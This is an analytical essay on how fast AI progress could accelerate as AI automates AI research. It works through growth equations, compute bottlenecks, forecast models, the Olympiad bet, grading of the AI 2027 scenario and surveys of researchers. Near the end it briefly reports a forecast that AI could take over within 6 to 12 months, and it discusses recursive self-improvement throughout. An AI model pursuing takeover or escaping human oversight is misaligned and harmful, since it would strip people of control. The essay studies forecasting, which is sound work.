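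The number of solutions also depends on how many problems a company tries and when it publishes. A company that gives its model 4,000 problems will report far more results than one that tries a dozen, even if the models are equally good. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on one day, so the public record jumps on that date whether the model produced them in a week or over several months. Cunningham and Rush had warned in August that companies might be making discoveries they weren't disclosing.

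The age of a problem also doesn't measure the size of the surge. The unit distance conjecture had stood since 1946, but its disproof did not put mathematics 80 years ahead of its trend. Measuring the surge by AI Impacts' method would require a long record of how many problems of comparable importance mathematicians solved each year, and importance is difficult to judge. The surge could well be a discontinuity in the number of open problems solved per month, but ECI rose at about its usual rate during the same period.

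The smooth index would not have been much help to someone who had to prepare for the results. The earlier comparison with a boat that one day reaches the next island seems to describe what happened in mathematics well. AI Impacts' reply, that people invest to cross such thresholds sooner, fits less well, because several companies were competing to do mathematics with AI and the number of solutions still rose from a few to hundreds within months.

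Pachocki thinks a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Those advances would improve AI itself, which new theorems mostly don't. But pretraining research should move more slowly than mathematics, because a computer can check a finished proof with little compute, whereas testing a new training method requires training models, and some methods show their value only at large scale. Of METR's three kinds of discovery, optimisation is the closest to this work, and it was the only one that had not clearly sped up by August, at least in public results.

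## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Growth models are meant to include the causes of progress. A curve fitted to past scores leaves these out, so it can't show what will happen as AI does more of the research that improves AI. Most growth models are more exact versions of Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty, and researchers use them to estimate whether AI adds to the effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

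### The research equation

Economists usually describe research with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute, and *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra effort helps. Most economists keep it at or below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *δ* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate,

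*g* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*,

which is Bostrom's ratio, with effort on top and difficulty underneath.

As long as people do the research, efficiency grows steadily only if their effort keeps growing too. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken more and more research effort.

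Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes

*g* = *δ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*),

up to a constant factor. It rises as *A* rises only if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means with *β* = 1 if the first doubling takes a year.

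| *λ* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years |

With *λ* = 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would take only 7.7 years. That is impossible, so the equation must fail before then, for example when software gets close to the best that the chips allow. With *λ* = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, although software still improves a thousandfold in twenty years.

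A *λ* of 1.2 is higher than most economists would accept, but *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5 give the same ratio of *λ* to *β*. Doubling times then shrink more slowly, with each doubling taking 93% as long as the one before. A ratio of 1 is a threshold like *k* = 1 in a nuclear pile, except that below it research slows down, while a chain reaction dies out.

### Estimates of the ratio

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, which would put the ratio above 1. They concluded that the first AI able to do all AI research could produce far better systems within months, even without more chips.

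In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also estimate that such an AI would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. The ratio then determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

Other estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1, but the ranges for chess and vision include 1. Small errors matter a lot because ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to opposite forecasts.

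### When thought can't replace experiments

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Most of the researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main limit on how much AI could speed up their field was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting in a queue, so a lot more thinking would not help enormously. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

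Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and thinking labour *L*, human or artificial, in the formula

*R* = (*γK*^*s* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*s*)^(1/*s*), where *s* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The weight *γ* sets the importance of compute, and *σ* measures how easily labour can replace it. Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, compute stays fixed and labour grows 100-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, research effort roughly doubles, and adding more labour would never more than double it. If *σ* is 1, effort grows tenfold, and the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. If *σ* is 2, effort grows 30-fold.

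Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from how companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Even the middle case makes an explosion much harder. If labour counts for half of research effort and compute is fixed, doubling the labour raises effort by a factor of only √2, so *λ*/*β* has to exceed 2 instead of 1, and all the central estimates above are below 2.

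A shortage of compute could also keep companies from using what they discover. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain in efficiency appeared only at large scale. If future discoveries are like this, AI researchers could find excellent methods but have to wait for bigger data centres to benefit from them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With fixed compute, they might have looked for and found other methods.

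### Davidson's model and the AI Futures model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to cover the whole transition from human to automated research. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson estimated the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the brain, as Cotra had. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks, and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. Each automated task adds to research effort, which improves the software, which then automates more tasks. With Davidson's own inputs, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

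The AI Futures model, which has 33 adjustable inputs, starts from METR's time horizons instead of the brain. In its three stages, AI first learns to do all of a company's coding, then matches the best human researcher, and finally becomes superintelligent. The second stage depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less when experiments have to wait for chips, so the model's main way around the compute bottleneck is better taste, which gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can keep accelerating without more compute.

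The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to one that fizzles until developers get more compute. The median date for full automation of coding is late 2030 with inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. The model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows within a year of automated coding, and a 43 percent chance that it follows within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip making and the wider economy.

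Many of the inputs are guesses, and some strongly affect the forecast. One sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this input alone could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters' previous model put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028, and they say the forecast moved later mostly because they better modelled how AI speeds up research, not because of new evidence. Kokotajlo, who also worked on the new model, considers it the best available but trusts its dates more than its estimates of takeoff speed.

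### METR's eight inputs

METR's Thomas Kwa built the simpler model to see which conclusions depend on all this detail. In it, research effort is

*R* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*,

where *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks. When AI can do half the tasks, each remaining one gets twice as much human labour, and when AI can do 99 percent, each gets 100 times as much. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and compute contribute. Kwa gives labour between 12 and 35 percent of the total weight, and assumes that AI could already do between a quarter and half of the tasks in January 2026.

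Kwa made several assumptions that slow progress in the model. Automation never quite reaches 100 percent, and tasks can't substitute for one another. Going from 50 to 73 percent automation requires 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Even so, the median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. By 2035, in most simulations, software is a thousand to ten million times as efficient and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

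AI could transform research without a self-sustaining acceleration, and Kwa's parameter ranges rule one out. At high levels of automation, the labour on each remaining task rises at most in proportion to *A*^0.67. Since *α* is at most 0.35, research effort rises at most in proportion to *A*^0.23. Ideas get harder to find at least in proportion to *A*^0.3, so progress would slow down if compute and staff stopped growing. The model's huge gains come from automation combined with rapid growth in compute.

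### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one.

Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff. If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. If efficiency lags, AI can do more kinds of task but has to spread the same compute across them.

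Each condition is a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, it is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

These rates are in logarithmic units, and correspond to growth of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The ratio for capability is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

The 1.93 is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days. The 0.46 is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more compute. The 1.31 comes from the lengths of METR's tasks and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The 0.61 measures how easily one research task can replace another.

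To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli points out that the 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose and weighted the ranges.

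The growth rate of efficiency matters most. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of more than ten. Counting only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale lowers efficiency growth from 0.92 to 0.09 a year, and the first ratio falls to about 0.1.

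The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Including it would make the conditions for an explosion harder to meet, perhaps much harder. But the model also does not allow full automation of research, and it treats an AI with better research taste than any human as merely more efficient. Changing either assumption could make an explosion more likely than it is in the simulations.

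### How much each new model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in a form that a company could check. In their calibration, software efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1. An increase of one unit in the logarithm of efficiency, which is a 2.7-fold gain, adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. The feedback sustains itself if

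1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1,

where *x* is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra ECI point. So *x* must be greater than about 0.15. A new model that scores one point higher has to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

They estimated the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear gain. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold. The true figure for that period is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one part of research.

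But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### From a twofold speed-up to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra works backward from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and asks how much faster the company's researchers must be working to explain that.

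Cotra's first assumption is that AI speeds up software progress but not the growth of training compute. If software normally provides a share *w* of progress, it has to improve 1 + 1/*w* times as fast to double the overall rate. That is 3 times as fast if the share is one half, and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of about 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up is uncertain and AI may not be responsible for all of it.

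She next assumes a Cobb-Douglas form in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important. With no extra compute, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, Cotra assumes that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at double speed. She estimates that after several months the necessary gain is about tenfold, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

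The result depends most on the assumption that labour and compute have equal weight. If labour's weight were 0.35, the top of Kwa's range, a 2.5-fold speed-up in software would need about 14 times as much labour. If it were 0.25, it would need 39 times as much. No amount of labour would be enough with equal weights and the strict bottleneck of *σ* = 0.5. The agreement with the staff's figure is therefore encouraging but not strong evidence. A 12-fold gain in labour and software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast would imply a labour weight of 0.37 to 0.44, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

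Anthropic's count of lines of code provides another rough check. In a note on researcher productivity, METR (2026) uses a Cobb-Douglas formula with coding and other work as its two inputs. If people used to spend a share *c* of their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, an eightfold increase in code multiplies their output by 8^*c*. If *c* is one third, output doubles. Even people who only coded would increase their output just eightfold, so a 12-fold gain means that AI also helps with other work, or that it has improved coding further since July. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

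Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate each other's work. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a twofold speed-up so far doesn't show that it will compound, because new ideas are getting harder to find, and that could still outweigh AI's further gains.

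### Easy gains and slow institutions

The most direct objection is that AI will quickly use up the improvements it is good at finding. Cunningham and colleagues cite a model in which research is like picking apples. A new AI system picks all the apples within its reach and then has little to do until a better system can reach higher.

They also show how progress could come in spurts. Suppose that training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by 49.5 percent, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further improvements to the cheaper process can then save less than 1 percent of the remaining cost. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

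But diminishing returns alone don't show that the feedback will die out. The exponent *β* already includes them, and researchers estimate it from years in which people were also using up the easiest ideas. The objection holds only if returns diminish faster in future than they have so far. That is plausible if AI mostly finds improvements that a computer can check with little compute, but much less plausible if it also learns to develop new designs.

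Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which both transformed society, though neither did so by itself.

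This argument is mainly about AI's effects on the world. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they could be right about hospitals even if AI research speeds up explosively. An AI company faces unusually few of the obstacles they describe, because it can give a new model to its own researchers before anyone else has it. But it still depends on other institutions for chips, power and income. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

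Kapoor and colleagues also make an argument about the feedback itself. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If a tenth of AI research remained beyond AI's reach, and that work could not be done differently, even infinitely fast AI could make research at most ten times as fast, though that would still be an enormous speed-up. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer systems, which should show whether the gap is growing.

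### Fast growth without a jump

In all of these models, progress can become extremely fast while remaining smooth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), for example, uses a capability index that runs from 0, when AI can do all machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and with the same compute, research is ten times as fast with AI at 1 as with AI at 0. Gan takes the length of the whole takeoff, 18 months, from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the example illustrates a possible path and is not a forecast.

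By Gan's formula, the index reaches about 0.29 after 12 months, 0.5 after 15 and 1 after 18. A straight-line projection from the first year's progress would give a takeoff of about 41 months. The index rises about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, though the curve has no break.

The simple equation behaves the same way. With *λ* = 1.2 and *β* = 1, software completes 20 doublings in 7.2 years, compared with about seven at its original rate of one doubling a year. It ends up almost 13 years ahead of its old trend, more than AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, but no single advance produces that lead.

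This smoothness is an assumption, not a result. The equations give efficiency a finite rate of change at every moment, so it can't jump, whatever numbers a modeller chooses. They show that a fast takeoff doesn't need a jump, which supports Christiano's view that progress can be both fast and continuous. But they aren't evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden change, because they can't produce one.

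In Kwa's formula, going from 98 to 99 percent automation doubles the labour on each remaining task, and full automation would remove the limit those tasks impose. Automating the last few tasks could therefore make research much faster within weeks. AI's abilities would start to improve much more quickly, but they would still rise continuously from their existing level rather than jump.

The standard equation treats research as a steady flow of small ideas, so it cannot produce a true jump. To produce one, a modeller would have to let a single discovery multiply efficiency at once. If the chips needed to use the discovery already existed, a tenfold gain could take effect as soon as somebody had trained a model with the new method. That would equal about two years of progress for software that normally becomes three times as efficient each year.

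Progress that looks gradual to developers could also look sudden to the public. Suppose a company on Gan's path released a new model every three months. The model released in month 15 would be halfway up the scale, and the next one would be at the top. The company's researchers would have seen the abilities in between appear one after another, but the public would see models go from the level of a very good engineer to better than any human scientist in a single release.

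## Predictions put to the test and surveys of researchers

Growth models can't show whether progress will be smooth, so another way to judge the rival views is to compare their supporters' predictions with what happened. This is difficult because people who disagree about the takeoff often make similar predictions about the years before it.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into this problem in late 2021 when they looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky suggested that ordinary programmers were more likely to earn $10 million a year, and someone was more likely to spend $10 trillion training one model, if Christiano was right than if he himself was, but Christiano didn't expect either to happen. They did disagree about whether world output would double over four years before the world ended, but Yudkowsky could have won that bet only shortly before the end.

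Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under its time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4 percent.

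In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results on the International Math Olympiad. DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. Neither company's system solved the sixth and hardest problem, so his other forecast was correct. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, people had argued over whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year, but the result met both deadlines.

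The strength of this evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

P(gold | Yudkowsky) / P(gold | Christiano) = 0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, a move from 50 to 67 percent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have moved only to 52 percent for Christiano.

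Even the factor of 2 is probably too high. Both men had thought gold was unlikely, and neither had spent long on the question. One reader suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano also warned beforehand that the result would be weak evidence on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because companies had invested little in proving theorems. Still, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, which is a factor of 2.3 in the odds. He would take it as a sign that engineering effort mattered more than steady scaling.

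AI won gold in the contest sooner than either man thought likely, but its result the year before was a clear sign that gold was near. In July 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, though they needed up to three days for some problems and people had to translate the questions into formal language. The 2025 systems read the questions as written and worked within the contest's time limits.

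### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, contains many more testable predictions. It describes month by month how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Progress in the scenario is extremely fast, but AI takes over research in stages.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compares actual progress with what its scenario predicted, and estimates the overall pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's. The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a pace of 75 percent, but AI Futures Project preferred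 to average by category because seven of them were about compute.

By August 2026 the figure had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some events in the scenario had still not happened. As far as the authors knew, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects. The leading American companies had also not secured themselves against skilled criminal groups. The biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, at least by the poll the authors had chosen.

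In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. This put an important measure about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of their own model. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate, which is very uncertain, is too high.

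FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company whose staff had studied the models behind the scenario and expected slower progress, also found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality a year later. But nobody can yet grade the scenario's most distinctive prediction, a takeoff in 2027, and a person who expects steady progress for another twenty years could have made similar forecasts of revenue and compute for 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. That forecast is also still pending, according to a two-year scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026).

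### Forecasts of slow progress

Few people who expected a plateau said exactly when it would come or at what level. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger networks would not become reliable reasoners without built-in rules for handling symbols. Models have since gone from failing at school mathematics to proving new theorems. Marcus could answer that much of this came from reinforcement learning and software tools, not from size alone, and that models still make things up. The matter can't be settled from his essay because he gave no date or score. Ge and colleagues did use their two-part model to predict a date for the plateau, but progress has continued past it.

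Expert panels have made forecasts that are easier to check. The table compares some of them with predictions from *AI 2027* and from a survey by the website AI Digest.

| Forecaster | Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
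| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | METR's 80 percent horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

The expert panel in the last two rows is LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to need five years to solve a third of a set of very hard programming problems. GPT-5.2 solved a third almost at once, but the set had only 15 problems, so it had solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

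The same panel's median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. If METR's horizon had kept doubling every four months from its May level of 3.1 hours, it would have reached eight hours by the end of October 2026.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, were further off than AI experts. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but a reader who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take 6 to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Four of the five predictions settled so far by AI Forecast Ledger failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any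 human by the end of 2025. This may not contradict Todd's finding, because the ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims and counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss.

Todd's finding is about the speed of AI progress. Experts who expect too little progress will often be surprised even if progress is smooth, so their errors are not evidence of sudden jumps.

### What surveys have asked

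AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them took part in 2023. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. It asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. In 2016, 12 percent of respondents answered "quite likely", 17 percent "likely", 21 percent "about even", 24 percent "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely". In 2022 and 2023, a narrow majority chose "about even" or higher.

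This question doesn't measure belief in a discontinuity, because progress can become ten times faster over five years without a jump, by speeding up about 58 percent a year. In answer to another question in 2022, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of human-level AI, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. A typical researcher therefore expected a much longer takeoff than *AI 2027* describes.

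In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported the views of 475 people, most of them academics, on whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. About 76 percent considered this unlikely or very unlikely. The answer depends on what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only months old, and a respondent who regarded large-scale reinforcement learning as a new method could have answered "unlikely" and still have foreseen the progress since. The question also didn't cover whether whatever else was needed would arrive gradually or suddenly. Byrnes, for example, doubts that scaling will be enough but expects a very sudden takeoff.

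*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with superforecasters and the general public. Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercial system that does better than 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039.

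The experts' views on AI's likely impact changed surprisingly little over nine months. The panel rates the impact it expects by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

### How wording and respondents shape the answers

Wording had a large effect on the answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be similar, but the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Both questions told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt, yet Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by saying that the question about occupations also requires companies to deploy the machines. They also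 report that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when the institute asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it asked for a 1-in-X chance and gave examples of rare events.

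The same critique objects to how LEAP first presented its results. The panel asked experts what share of its members would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities. If every expert were certain that 23 percent of the panel would call progress rapid, they would all put the chance of a majority saying so at zero. The institute later corrected the wording.

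The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the AI Digest survey as a way to track something like the *AI 2027* worldview. Its respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is about 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI. The AI Digest respondents' accuracy on benchmarks counts in their favour, but it doesn't show that they know what benchmark scores imply for human-level AI.

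*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. This does not show whether they expect smooth or sudden progress, since a person could support slowing or stopping because progress is fast, because it might jump, or because of the harm existing models do.

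### Forecasts in November 2026

METR's report and the results in mathematics led several well-known forecasters to expect faster progress. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

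Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They support this with several extrapolations, most of which point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations rely heavily on the same METR estimates and Anthropic figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

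Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This forecast is about speed, so it doesn't contradict his view that progress is continuous.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. His median date for full automation was 2040. A 20 percent chance in about two years is still large for such an event, so he and Patel disagree less about the near future than their central dates suggest.

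These forecasts have changed direction before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had thought. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should revise immediately, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that people are reacting too slowly, though a few revisions in one year could also be chance.

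### Using forecasts that nobody can check yet

In an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to judge its methods by. A weather forecaster can check a 20 percent chance of rain against what happened on hundreds of days with that forecast, but human-level AI will arrive at most once. Accurate predictions of next year's benchmark scores are a poor substitute, because the hard part is knowing which score matters.

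They do find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates. But these methods aren't independent, because survey respondents and traders follow the same news and read about the same models. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions.

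They recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for an unlikely war without first agreeing on its probability. A government can't learn from a figure like Erdil's 20 percent whether a policy would lower it, so they would rather ask how the forecast changes under different policies. They also want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends, and they want planners to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Two of their examples are AI completing multi-week software projects without help, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.
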